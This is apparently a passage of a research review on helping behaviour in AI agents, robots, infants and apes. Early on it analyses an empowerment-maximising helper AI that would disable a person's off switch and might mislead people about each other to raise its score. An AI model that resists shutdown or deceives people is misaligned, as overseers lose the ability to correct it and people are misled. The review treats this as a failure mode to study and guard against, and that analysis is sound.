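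The other claims about behaviour come from mathematical analysis of very small models or from informal argument. One of these models concerns the conflict between keeping options open and using them. A person orders the helper to do A or B, both irreversible, and gives the wrong order 10% of the time. If the helper acts at once, her capability for each goal is 0.89. If it first asks her to confirm, her capability rises to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay. The helper asks once and then obeys, because she could not achieve A if it never carried out the order.

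That handles the family's case better than plain empowerment does, but it assumes a helper that ignores everything after the decision. Heitzig and Potham note that a helper that cares about later power would ask more often, since every delay keeps the choice open. With a decision as lasting as having a child, asking repeatedly could amount to obstruction.

Some of the predicted behaviour would be harmful in other ways. A helper that contributes a lot to someone's power has a reason to prevent her from switching it off for good. In a numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the helper running and 90 without it. The helper disables the button that would destroy it unless she is very unlikely to use that button. It leaves the pause button working only if the chance that she presses it at each opportunity is below about one in eleven.

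The helper might also mislead people about each other. If people would cooperate only when each wrongly expected the others to, that false belief could make everyone better able to achieve their goals, which would raise the helper's score. Heitzig and Potham propose penalizing the helper for the gap between people's beliefs about each other and its own predictions. They also call for independent attempts to make the whole approach fail.

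*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions a more modest use of the measure, which is to limit a helper that otherwise serves one person. The helper could infer its partner's goal and pursue it, but only through actions that don't reduce the long-term power of everyone affected. In Disempower-Grid, this limit should discourage the helper from freezing the bystander to save the partner a few steps, but it would still allow the helper to leave a trapped bystander where she was.

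## Do agents help when another's need affects their own state?

An other-empowerment objective can give a helper a reason to act even when its partner needs nothing, because more options always count as better. A rival approach bases helping on need. The designer gives the helper an internal variable, such as energy, that it has to keep near a target, and makes the partner's shortage disturb the helper too. The idea comes from homeostasis, the process that keeps an animal's body within the limits of survival.

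Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, used this idea in reinforcement learning. Each agent has a drive D, a number that grows as its energy moves away from the target. Its reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

reward = β × (D before − D after)

The constant β sets the scale. An agent earns a reward by eating when it is hungry and loses one when it becomes hungry.

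### Seeing hunger and being disturbed by it

The first environment imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. At each step, the helper either eats or passes food to its partner, who can't act. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. A helper whose drive depends only on its own energy should always eat, since passing food risks leaving it hungry and brings it no benefit.

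In two of the four conditions, Yoshida and Man coupled the helper to its partner by changing its drive to

D = D_helper + 0.5 × D_partner

Suppose the helper is well fed and its partner is hungry. If we ignore β, passing the food earns the helper 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47 and carries a 10% risk of losing 2.94, an expected loss of 0.29, so passing is better over a single step. If both are hungry, the helper gains more by feeding itself first. If both are well fed, the helper should eat again, because its own risk of hunger counts twice as much as its partner's.

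Yoshida and Man trained 20 helpers in each condition.

| Condition | Helper observes partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the helper learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely shared |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely shared |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Shared often, whether or not the partner was hungry |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Shared more selectively, when the partner was hungry |

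Observation alone produced no sharing. Coupling alone did, but the helper couldn't tell when its partner was hungry and gave her more food than she needed. The same pattern appeared in a corridor where the helper had to carry food to a trapped partner. There, energy varies continuously around a target of 0, and the drive is the square of energy, so overfeeding does harm. A portion that raises the partner's energy from −0.5 to −0.4 lowers her drive by 0.09, while one that raises it from 0.1 to 0.2 increases her drive by 0.03. Helpers that were coupled but couldn't see her energy fed her at many different energy levels.

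In a third environment, both agents could move around, but either could have an accident or run so low on energy that it couldn't move until the other fed it. Only coupled helpers learned to rescue their partners, even though an uncoupled helper might have had a selfish reason to do so, since it could need rescuing later.

In the first environment, observation was almost certain to fail, because nothing the helper saw of its partner could change its reward. Coupling's success is also less surprising than the word "empathy" suggests, because the reward is the helper's own relief plus half of its partner's. A designer who added a reward for relieving the partner could produce the same formula. The partner's hunger never lowers the helper's energy, and the helper doesn't sense the combined drive, so being affected by another's need here means being rewarded for reducing it. The results show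 that this motive is enough to produce help, but not how an agent could acquire it.

### Reading hunger from an expression

These helpers either had no information about their partner's energy or received the exact value from the simulator. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, replaced the exact value with an outward expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed network computes from an agent's energy. The helper has access to its own energy and expression, so it can learn to infer energy from expression. It then uses this to estimate its partner's energy from its partner's expression.

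The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived in the corridor, with 95% confidence intervals. The helpers in the first and third columns received the estimated energy as an observation.

| Estimate of partner's energy | Observation only | Coupling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the helper's own expressions | 342 ± 36 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,812 ± 368 |
| Untrained | 295 ± 26 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,182 ± 791 |

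Learning to read expressions made a clear difference for helpers that had both observation and coupling. For helpers with coupling alone, the intervals with and without this learning overlap. Yoshida and Man didn't expect an untrained estimate to work, and they suggest it may have worked because energy was continuous in this environment.

The method depends on both agents expressing hunger in the same way. A robot that learned from its own signals would not learn how to read a person's face, and it would also need to know which levels of which variables were good for that person. Coupling therefore removes the need to infer the partner's goal only if the designer specifies the partner's needs.

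### Disabling the coupling

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the contrast in an agent simple enough to inspect completely. This is one independent researcher's work, in two very small environments where nothing happens by chance. The agent is recurrent, meaning that part of its internal state feeds back into the next step. It doesn't learn. Sanyal wrote its rules by hand, and it chooses actions by predicting how they would change its own internal state. Its distress is

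distress = own shortage + λ × partner's shortage

where λ is the strength of the coupling.

In the simpler environment, the helper has one item of food and an energy of 0.55, while its partner's energy is 0.20. The helper eats the food unless λ is above about 0.91. With λ at 0.95, it passes the food and ends at 0.54, with its partner at 0.44. Without coupling, it eats the food and ends at 0.79, with its partner at 0.19. The next table breaks down the decision, with positive numbers favouring passing the food and negative numbers favouring eating it.

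| Part of the helper's score | No coupling | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence (how good its state is) | −0.500 | −0.100 |
| Arousal | 0.150 | 0.208 |
| Distress | −0.050 | −0.031 |
| Total | −0.400 | 0.077 |

Coupling greatly reduces the disadvantage of passing the food, but the helper passes it only because passing has an advantage in arousal. Most of that advantage, 0.150, was present without coupling, and the coupled helper would have eaten the food if passing had lacked that 0.150. The switch to helping therefore depends partly on a feature of the controller that has nothing to do with the partner.

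The second environment is a corridor with food at one end, the partner at the other and a hazard between them. The coupled helper fetched the food and handed it over at step 9. Helping stopped in both environments when Sanyal either switched off the coupling or fed the helper a false reading of its partner's energy. A sham operation that left the coupling intact changed nothing. The false reading is the more informative test because it shows that the helper was responding to its partner's actual condition, not just to an additional disturbance.

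Coupling didn't always lead to help. When living and moving used more energy, no coupling strength up to 1 produced a rescue. An observer who saw only the behaviour might conclude that these agents were indifferent, although they had the same coupling as the ones that helped.

Sanyal acknowledges that observation could not affect this agent's decisions when λ is 0, because that setting removes the only way the partner's state can influence them. He also argues that the coupling isn't a disguised social reward, because the score has no separate term for the partner's welfare. But the score includes distress, which includes the partner's shortage. If the agent had instead been given an explicit reward for the partner's welfare, removing it would have stopped the helping too.

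When a partner's need disturbs an agent's own state, it is unclear whether the agent helps to end that need or only to end its own disturbance. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws a related distinction between empathy, which involves knowing that the other person is the source of the feeling, and emotional contagion, which can occur without that knowledge. It describes an unresolved debate over whether helping that follows contagion reflects empathy or the helper's wish to relieve its own distress.

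Someone upset by a crying child can comfort the child or leave the room. The helper had no way to leave in any of these environments. If Sanyal's agent could switch off its coupling, it would probably do so and then eat the food, because that would remove the disturbance without using energy. Adding this option would be a simple test of motive, though a designer could make the agent pass by having it judge the option with the coupling still on.

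### Partners who take advantage

A hungry partner behind a mesh can't exploit a generous helper. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, studied partners who can. Their agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent predicts its partner's next move and chooses the action with the highest expected value of

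(1 − λ) × own points + λ × partner's points

Here λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, agents that predicted their partner's behaviour still mostly defected, even when they learned about the partner during play. This is a fairer test of observation than the food experiments, because in a repeated game a selfish player can have a reason to cooperate with a partner who cooperates in return.

When both agents gave each other's points enough weight, they cooperated. When only one did, the other exploited it. In a single round, any weight λ above 0.4 on the partner's points makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. At 0.5, cooperating with a defector is worth 2.5 to the concerned agent and defecting is worth 1, so it keeps cooperating and gets no points while its partner gets 5 each round. Albarracin and colleagues chose the value of λ themselves, and say their model covers concern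 for another's welfare but not sharing the other's feelings.

### Finishing someone else's action

An unexpected event can also disturb a helper. In *Emergence of Altruistic Behavior Through the Minimization of Prediction Error* (2016), Baraglia, Nagai and Asada proposed that reducing the resulting prediction error could lead to helping. Baraglia's doctoral thesis, *Prediction Error Minimization for the Emergence of Prosocial Helping Behavior* (2016), presents the full model and offers an explanation of how infants might begin to help at about 14 months, before they clearly distinguish their own goals from other people's. One piece of evidence for the model is that infants also help simple animated shapes, which makes shared emotion a less likely explanation.

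The robot first performs actions itself and counts which movement follows which. If it has reached for a toy car four times and pushed it three times afterwards, it gives pushing a probability P of 0.75 whenever it sees someone reach for the car. It also remembers the usual delay T. If the push hasn't come after a longer time t, the prediction error grows:

error = P × (1 − e^(T − t))

Once the error exceeds 60% of P, the robot makes the missing movement itself. Because the threshold is a share of P, the robot's confidence cancels out, so it acts on a weak guess as readily as on a strong one. An earlier simulation used a fixed threshold of 0.6, which kept the system from acting when its confidence was low.

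Baraglia tested the model on iCub, a humanoid robot, in ten trials with five people. The robot had learned to push a toy car and to cover a marker. When a participant reached for either object but didn't complete the action, after about five seconds the robot pushed the car in 80% of cases and covered the marker in 100%. It did nothing when the participant tried a movement that had had no effect on that object in training, such as pushing the marker.

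In one failure, a participant withdrew his hand and began something else, but the robot finished the action he had abandoned. This resembles Warneken and Tomasello's control condition, in which the adult threw the marker away on purpose. The model treats any interrupted action as one the person still wants completed, so it can't distinguish someone who has failed from someone who has changed his mind.

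Finishing someone else's action also helps them only if it doesn't matter who does it. A car ends up in much the same place whoever pushes it, but a robot that sees someone reach for a mug may pick up the mug and keep it. In the earlier simulation, from Baraglia, Nagai and Asada's *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior*, the most experienced system acted in 55% of the cases where someone had failed but helped in only 19%. Four-fifths of its unhelpful actions were of this kind, where the predicted movement was not the one that would have helped.

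In *State Prediction for Development of Helping Behavior in Robots*, Baraglia, Nagai and Asada proposed fixing this by having the robot predict the result instead of the movement. The robot would treat the person's hand as another object, predict that the hand and the ball would meet, and bring the ball to the hand. This would look much more like help, but the robot would still be correcting a prediction, and Baraglia says it has no intention to help.

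The thesis also includes a study with 18 people on when a robot should step in. One robot waited until its prediction error was high, another helped whenever it could, and a third waited to be asked. The robot that helped whenever it could performed best. Participants preferred being in control to working with the robot that waited for high prediction error, which is the closest of the three to the proposed account of infants.

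## What did infants and apes do in helping experiments?

Baraglia's model was meant partly to explain how infants begin to help. In experiments on helping, researchers staged a problem that the infant or ape could solve and compared the results with a control condition.

### Ten problems for 18-month-olds

The dropped marker was one of ten problems that Warneken and Tomasello staged for 24 infants. A man the infants had just met acted out each problem, and each had a control version with the same objects. The problems were of four kinds, and the table gives an example of each.

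| Kind of problem | The man needs help | Control version |
|---|---|---|
| Object out of reach | He drops a marker and can't reach it | He throws the marker down on purpose |
| Obstacle | He wants to put magazines in a cabinet but bumps into its closed doors | He bumps into the doors while lifting the magazines on top of the cabinet |
| Wrong result | A book slips off as he tries to add it to a stack | He places the book beside the stack |
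| Wrong means | A spoon falls through a hole in a box, and he gropes for it through the hole, unaware of a flap on the side | He throws the spoon into the box on purpose |

Each infant saw five of the problems and the control versions of the other five, so for each problem the researchers could compare 12 infants who saw someone in difficulty with 12 who didn't. After each mishap, the man looked only at the object for ten seconds, then back and forth between the object and the child for another ten. He never asked for help, but in the last ten seconds he also said something like "My marker!"

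In six of the ten problems, infants did the helpful action significantly more often than in the control version. They handed over the marker, a clothespin and a ball of paper, put the book on the stack, opened the cabinet and retrieved the spoon through the flap. The other four problems, including the one with the man's cap, showed no significant difference, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected with groups of 12.

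All but two of the infants helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of their helpful acts came in the first ten seconds, before the man looked at them, so neither speech nor eye contact can explain most of this help. His outstretched arm might have worked as a request in other tasks, but he didn't reach out at the cabinet, where his hands were full.

The three chimpanzees were between three and four and a half years old. Humans had raised them all their lives, and the person who needed help was a caretaker they saw every day. When she was reaching for something, Alex handed it over in 5 of 13 trials, Alexandra in 10 and Annet in 9. In the control versions, they did so in 0, 3 and 0 trials. The difference was significant for each animal, and together they helped in 62% of the trials in which she was reaching.

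None of the chimpanzees helped reliably with the other three kinds of problem, even in two extra tasks where the difficulty was more obvious and they had longer to respond. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes it easier to recognise what the person wants and how to help. The reaching tasks were also more familiar, because people had previously rewarded the chimpanzees for handing over objects they were holding, though not for fetching objects.

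The comparison between the species is uneven because the infants helped a stranger, while the chimpanzees helped a familiar caretaker. The caretaker also had to call the chimpanzees by name more often to keep their attention.

### Younger infants and later replications

Warneken and Tomasello (2007), in *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, tested 24 younger infants on the six problems that had worked earlier. They helped more often than in the control versions only when the man was reaching for something. The infants helped in 39% of those trials and in 28% of all trials in which he had a problem. Eighteen of the 24 helped at least once.

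The evidence is strong for the paper ball (p < 0.0001) and weaker for the clothespin. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count a difference only in the direction they expected. A two-sided test of the clothespin result would give a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

As with the older infants, most help came quickly, 71% of it in the first ten seconds. In three-quarters of their helpful acts, the infants passed the object on without keeping it first. This makes it less likely that they picked it up for themselves and gave it away only when they saw the man's open hand.

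Some failures seem to have had little to do with motivation. Before the man came in, each infant had opened the flap on the box to get a toy. When the spoon fell in, some copied his mistake and felt for it through the hole. They apparently understood what he wanted but didn't think of the flap.

Other researchers have since repeated the out-of-reach task. According to Kopp and colleagues, infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru helped in such situations from their second year and did little or nothing in control conditions. How often they helped varied between countries.

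Slightly older children can help without seeing anyone struggle. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) describes an experiment, published by Warneken in 2013, in which children of 25 and 28 months solved a problem for an adult who had not noticed it, for example because she was facing away. The children intervened more often when there was a problem than when there was not. The adult did not reach for anything or look frustrated, so the children must have recognised the problem from the situation.

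### Reaching and reward

Three chimpanzees raised by humans can't show what chimpanzees in general would do, so Warneken and colleagues tested 36 chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, alongside 36 infants aged 18 months. The chimpanzees were wild-born orphans confiscated from poachers, and they had almost never interacted with the man who needed help.

Each chimpanzee trial began with two experimenters, a man and a woman, struggling over a wooden stick. The woman won it and left it where the chimpanzee could reach it but the man couldn't. In the infant trials, one woman snatched a pen from another who was writing a letter and put it on a stool out of the writer's reach.

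The researchers then varied whether the person reached for the object or only looked at it, and whether the person held up a reward or had none. The reward was a piece of banana for the chimpanzees and a toy cube for the infants, who could drop it down a tube to make a jingling sound. Each combination had nine chimpanzees and nine infants, who each had ten trials.

Both chimpanzees and infants helped more when the person reached (p < 0.001), but the researchers detected no effect of the reward in either species. Among those who saw the person reach, 12 of 18 chimpanzees and 16 of 18 infants helped at least once. The numbers in a follow-up test imply that six chimpanzees and six infants also helped at least once without seeing a reach.

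The infants did want the cubes, since they used them in the game 57 of the 58 times they were offered one. But with only nine subjects in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of reward. Rewards may even reduce later helping. Warneken and Tomasello (2009), in *Varieties of altruism in children and chimpanzees*, report that 20-month-olds who had received material rewards for helping did so less once the rewards stopped.

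The condition without reaching is a weaker control than a marker thrown down on purpose, because the person had still just lost the object and kept looking at it. If nothing happened for 30 seconds, the person also called the subject by name and looked back and forth between the subject and the object. The experiment shows that a visible attempt to reach the object increases helping, but it has no condition in which the person plainly doesn't want the object.

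Those last 30 seconds amounted to an appeal, and the chimpanzees relied on it more than the infants did. Infants gave 77% of their help before the appeal began, compared with 47% for chimpanzees. Warneken and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the difference, partly because the chimpanzees sometimes climbed around the room before coming back to help.

In a separate check, a stick was left in the hallway with nobody there. The chimpanzees took it in 39 of 72 trials but put it back outside only five times, so it is unlikely that they simply liked moving sticks.

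### Helping at some cost

Warneken and colleagues then retested the 18 chimpanzees and 22 infants who had helped at least once, without rewarding any of them. This time the chimpanzees had to climb into a passage 2.5 metres above the hallway to get the stick. The infants had to cross an obstacle course with two large soft-toy snakes in the way.

Both species kept helping, and their rates did not differ significantly. However, whether the person reached no longer affected how often they helped. The researchers suggest that the subjects had learned in the earlier experiment that the person wanted the object. In support of this, individuals who had helped more in that experiment also helped more in this one, with a correlation of 0.68.

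The test excluded everyone who had never helped, so it shows that willing helpers will accept a little extra effort, but not how many chimpanzees or infants would. The best evidence that the chimpanzees were responding to the person is that they brought the stick down in only 4 of 36 trials when nobody was present, though they always climbed up for a piece of banana.

### Opening a door for another chimpanzee

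In both of these experiments, chimpanzees helped a human, and they might have learned earlier in life that giving things to people brings rewards. Warneken and colleagues designed a third experiment in which the task was new to the chimpanzees and the partner was another chimpanzee.

The partner could see food behind a door that a chain held shut. Only the helper, in a separate room, could release the chain by removing a peg. The helper couldn't see the food and had no access to it. In the control condition, the food was behind a different door, which neither of them could open, so releasing the chain didn't help the partner. Nine helpers had five trials in each condition.

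| | Partner wants to go through the chained door | Partner wants to go through the other door |
|---|---|---|
| Chain released, first two trials | 67% | 56% |
| Chain released, last two trials | 89% | 39% |
| Average time before release | 20 seconds | 32 seconds |

Overall, helpers released the chain more often when it was useful than when it was not (p = 0.025). This test was again one-sided, and a two-sided test would put the result at about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The evidence is stronger that helpers got better at distinguishing the two situations over time (p < 0.01).

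The control rate is high partly because the researchers couldn't control what the partner chimpanzee did. In 47% of the control trials, the partner left the other door at some point and approached the chained one. Helpers were more likely to release the chain when this happened. They may have taken the approach as a sign of what the partner wanted, or the partner's presence at the door may simply have drawn their attention to the chain. Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018), in *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*, reject the second explanation, while Jensen, Tennie and Call (2018), in *Reply to ‘Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct’*, consider the evidence for helping unclear.

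The helpers were not related to their partners and never begged for food after letting them through. Helpers and partners never swapped roles, so a helper couldn't expect the same favour in return. In a later experiment that Warneken and Tomasello describe in their 2009 review, chimpanzees opened a door more readily for a partner who had previously opened one for them.

### Passing tools on request

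In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009) put pairs of chimpanzees in neighbouring transparent booths. One needed a stick to pull in a container of juice, and the other needed a straw to drink from a container on the wall. They could pass things or put an arm through a hole in the partition, but it was too high for either to reach a tool on the other's floor, so neither could draw attention to that tool by rattling it.

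In most trials, each chimpanzee had the tool that the other needed. They passed a tool in 170 of 288 such opportunities (59%). In the control condition, each already had the right tool, and a tool changed hands only once.

About three-quarters of the transfers followed a request, usually made by putting an arm through the hole. In 15%, the helper handed over the tool without an explicit request, and in the remaining 11% the partner took it. Partners who made a request got a tool in 82% of trials, compared with 23% for those who didn't.

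Yamamoto and colleagues also looked at 47 trials in which a chimpanzee with a stick watched its partner struggle to reach the juice without one. It offered the stick voluntarily in seven of them, or 15%. They conclude that watching a struggle made no difference, because 15% of all transfers were voluntary too. But that second figure is a share of transfers, not trials. The comparable figure is 9%, since voluntary transfers occurred in 25 of the 288 opportunities. Watching may have made voluntary offers slightly more likely, though seven cases are too few to tell.

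The six pairs behaved very differently. Three were a mother and her seven-year-old offspring, and the other three were two unrelated adult females, one dominant over the other.

| Helper and partner | Trials in which the partner asked | Trials in which the helper passed a tool | Transfers that followed a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers and offspring, in both directions | 89% | 122 of 144 | 95 |
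| Subordinate female helping dominant | 64% | 36 of 72 | 32 |
| Dominant female helping subordinate | 11% | 12 of 72 | 0 |

All 36 transfers from subordinate to dominant females came from one chimpanzee, Mari, who had two partners. Another subordinate, Puchi, never gave her partner a tool. The dominant females gave tools only when they had not been asked. The evidence for helping on request outside families therefore comes from only one animal.

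In most of these trials, a helper might have hoped to get its own missing tool in exchange. To test this, Yamamoto and colleagues fixed the roles in the mother–offspring pairs for 24 trials, so that only one of the two had anything to give. Tools still passed between them in 90% of trials, and the rate didn't fall over time. The helpers evidently didn't need to expect an immediate return to keep helping.

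Requests don't always make chimpanzees more generous. Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues (2016), in *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, list an experiment in which chimpanzees chose between a token that brought food only to them and one that also fed a partner. The chimpanzees were least generous to partners who begged. Competition over food may explain the difference from experiments with tools, since a tool is of little use to a chimpanzee that can't use it to get anything.

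### Choosing the right tool

A helper with only one tool to offer can satisfy a request without understanding it. Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2012), in *Chimpanzees' flexible targeted helping based on an understanding of conspecifics' goals*, let helpers choose from a tray of seven objects. These were a stick, a straw, a hose, a chain, a rope, a brush and a belt (Live Science, *Chimps Can Get Inside Others' Heads Just Like Humans*). Five chimpanzees took part, in mother-offspring pairs, and the partner needed either the stick or the straw.

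Helpers offered the stick or the straw about 80% to 100% of the time, according to Live Science. They may simply have learned which objects were useful for getting juice. To test whether helpers chose the tool their partner needed, the researchers compared trials in which the helper could see the partner's booth with trials in which it couldn't.

In one trial with a clear view, Pal responded to her mother Pan's request by giving her the right tool, a straw. With the view blocked, Cleo offered her mother, Chloe, a straw, then a hose and a brush, and finally the stick she needed. *Study shows chimps able to understand needs of others* (2012) describes helpers in the blocked condition as offering tools one after another in random order. Partners made requests in both conditions, so helpers evidently couldn't tell from the request alone which tool to give and had to see the task.

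However, one chimpanzee, Pan, tended to offer the brush first, whichever tool her offspring needed. Once the researchers removed the brush, she typically chose the right tool.

Even chimpanzees with a clear view rarely gave anything unless asked. Scientific American's *Chimpanzees Help, But Only When Asked* argues that their helping can't be limited by an inability to infer the partner's goal, because they could infer it and still did nothing until the partner asked.

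### Chimpanzees and bonobos in the same task

Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, but researchers have tested them less often. Nolte and Call (2021), in *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, gave six pairs of each species the same task at Leipzig Zoo. The two apes in a pair sat in neighbouring cages, each with a machine full of grapes. One type of machine worked with a stick and the other with a plastic block. The helper received three tools and could keep using her own machine after giving one away. The partner had no tools, except in the control condition, where she had her own set.

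The bonobos passed 246 tools, only nine of them in the control condition. They passed a tool in at least 133 of the 384 sessions (35%) in which the partner needed one. The chimpanzees did so in 2 of 288 sessions, and both times a mother was helping her daughter. These totals include a cooperative version of the task, in which neither ape got any grapes until both had used a tool. The bonobos also had a second round of the helping task.

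All the bonobo transfers came from the four pairs of females. Neither of the two pairs with a male shared anything, but the same male was in both, so this may reflect that individual more than male bonobos in general. Each ape took part in two pairs, so the six pairs of each species involved only six animals.

Bonobo helpers were more likely to give a tool when the partner reached through the mesh. Partners reached in 60% of sessions before they got the right tool and in 10% afterwards. Reaching didn't clearly drop after they received a wrong tool, which suggests that they weren't asking for just any object.

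The helpers didn't choose tools carefully. Their first offer was correct about as often as a random choice would be, and they often handed over one tool after another. They had little reason to be selective, because they lost nothing by giving away an extra tool.

In the cooperative version, where the helper was also rewarded, the bonobos that shared began to do so consistently as the sessions went on, whereas their transfers in the helping task remained scattered. The chimpanzees still gave nothing, even though this meant losing their own grapes too, so their failure in the helping task is poor evidence that they were indifferent to the partner. Nolte and Call suggest that the chimpanzees may have seen the task as a competition, because each had practised alone and eaten all the grapes.

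Several factors could also explain the difference from Yamamoto and colleagues' results. Nolte and Call's helpers had their own machines to operate, and the partners could put only their fingers through the mesh, not a whole arm. Nolte and Call point to another experiment in which helpers with a juice-soaked towel as a distraction released a peg for a partner in only 50% to 55% of trials, compared with about 75% in the door experiment. Family ties may also matter, since mothers and offspring made most of the transfers in the 2009 experiment, and the only two chimpanzee transfers at Leipzig came from a mother. An earlier comparison of the two species found that neither transferred tools to a partner in need.

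### The effects of need, request and reward

In the table, reaching counts as a sign of need when a person reached for an object, and as a request when an ape reached towards a helper. This distinction is partly a convention, because reaching can be either.

| Species | Task | Effect of need | Effect of request | Effect of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants, 18 months | Ten everyday problems | More help in six | Nobody asked, and most help came before eye contact | Not tested |
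| Infants, 14 months | Six of the same problems | More help in three, all with reaching | Nobody asked, and most help came before eye contact | Not tested |
| Chimpanzees, human-raised | Similar problems | More help, but only with reaching | Not tested | Not tested |
| Infants, 18 months | Handing over a pen | More help when the person reached | 23% of help came after a direct appeal | None found |
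| Chimpanzees, sanctuary | Handing over a stick | More help when the person reached | 53% of help came after a direct appeal | None found |
| Chimpanzees, sanctuary | Opening a door | More help, increasingly so over time | Not tested separately | Not tested |
| Chimpanzees, three family pairs and three unrelated pairs | Passing a stick or straw | Almost no transfers without need | 82% success with a request, 23% without | Help continued with no immediate return |
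| Chimpanzees, family pairs | Choosing among seven objects | Better choices when the helper could see the task | Little help without one | Not tested |
| Bonobos | Passing a stick or block | Few transfers without need | More transfers when the partner reached | More consistent transfers |
| Chimpanzees, zoo | Passing a stick or block | Two transfers, both with need | Too few transfers to tell | No transfers even with a reward |

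## Why do researchers disagree about what those experiments show?

Most researchers agree that infants hand dropped markers to strangers and that chimpanzees sometimes pass each other tools, but they disagree about why. A child may help because she was born inclined to or because her parents encouraged it, and a chimpanzee that unchains a door for a partner may only have been curious about the chain.

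### Is children's helping unlearned?

Warneken's *The Development of Altruistic Behavior* argues against the view that people start out selfish and help only after learning norms that restrain them. Its main evidence is that infants help strangers soon after their first birthday, before anyone could have taught them much about norms. His *Precocious Prosociality* (2015) adds that evolution may have favoured early helping, because children's help in traditional societies affects how well adults can provide for themselves.

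The main experimental support is a 2008 study of 20-month-olds by Warneken and Tomasello. In the first phase, children who helped received a material reward, praise or no response, depending on their group. In the second phase, the rewards stopped. According to *Helping Infants to Help* (Vreden, Köster and colleagues, 2026), children who had received material rewards then helped less than those in the other two groups. The review *Why help others?* adds that children were no less likely to help when it meant giving up a chance to play.

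*Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* attributes the drop to overjustification, the idea that people rewarded for something they already like doing can come to see the reward as their reason for doing it, and then lose interest when the rewards stop. The paper also describes an experiment in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after an adult promised them a reward. That result seems to contradict overjustification, but the experiment measured help while a reward was on offer, whereas the 2008 study measured it after the rewards had ended.

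The 2008 result suggests that 20-month-olds have some reason to help other than getting toys. It doesn't show that the reason is unlearned, because a child who had learned to enjoy helping at home could lose interest in the same way. Children who were used to receiving a toy might also have been disappointed when they didn't get one.

Encouragement can increase helping in younger infants. Science News' *How to help your toddler be helpful (with caveats)* describes an experiment by Dahl and colleagues with infants aged 12 to 15 months. Adults told some of the infants that a person had dropped something and couldn't reach it, and asked if they wanted to help. These infants helped twice as often as those who got no encouragement, and they kept helping more in several later trials after the encouragement stopped.

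This encouragement also told the infants what the problem was, so they may have helped more because they understood the situation better, not because they cared more about the person. Age also seems to matter. *Parental Presence and Encouragement Do Not Influence Helping in Young Children* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2013) found no effect of encouragement at 24 months, when children may no longer need an adult to point out a fallen object.

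A few minutes of reciprocal play can also make children more likely to help. In *Rethinking natural altruism*, Cortes Barragan and Dweck (2014) compared one- and two-year-olds who had played reciprocally with an adult, for example by passing a toy back and forth, with others who had played alongside a friendly adult. According to UCLA's *Stanford psychologists show that altruism is not simply innate* (2014), the reciprocal group was three times as likely to help the adult pick up fallen items, and among older children it was twice as likely.

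Cortes Barragan and Dweck take this result as evidence against the claim that young children are naturally altruistic. It may also affect how other experiments should be interpreted, because researchers often play with a child before a test to put her at ease. However, an adult who passes a toy back and forth engages with the child more than one who plays alongside her, so the children may have responded to the attention rather than the reciprocity.

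Other findings suggest that young children don't keep track of who owes whom. Slides by Warneken for the National Academies report that a partner's earlier behaviour had no effect on children aged two and a half. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, 23 infants gave fruit to an adult who begged for it and gave nothing in return. Ten did so on every trial. The researchers acknowledge that earlier experience of give and take at home may have shaped this generosity.

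Vreden and colleagues ran the largest recent study of upbringing, testing 273 infants in rural Uganda, urban Uganda and the United Kingdom. When the infants were 16 months old, each mother asked hers to put three objects in a box, and the researchers rated how insistent she was on a scale from 0 to 3. When the infants were 16 and 22 months old, an experimenter dropped cups, a bottle and a bottle lid and reached for them, which gave the infant five chances to help without being asked.

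Infants with more insistent mothers helped more in both tasks and at all three sites. In the researchers' model, each extra point of insistence multiplied the odds of helping the experimenter by about 1.5, so a 40% chance of helping would become about 50%. Pleading and explaining, which nearly all the British mothers did, did not predict helping in the British sample and were too rare in Uganda to analyse.

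Helping also differed by site, but which infants helped most depended on the task. Infants in rural Uganda helped the experimenter more than infants at the other two sites, who did not differ significantly from each other. British infants put the most objects in the box when their mothers asked. According to Vreden and colleagues, *Maternal Socialisation and Infant Helping in Uganda and the UK* (Buryn-Weitzel, Marshall and Holden, 2025) compared 43 British and 39 rural Ugandan infants and also found more helping in Uganda. Over 85% of the Ugandan mothers in that study expected an 18-month-old to help, compared with 35% of the British mothers.

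None of this shows that insistence causes helping, because insistent mothers may differ from others in many ways. Vreden and colleagues also didn't preregister their study (publish the analysis plan in advance). The British result conflicts with an earlier study, which found that pleading and explaining were associated with more helping in urban Germany.

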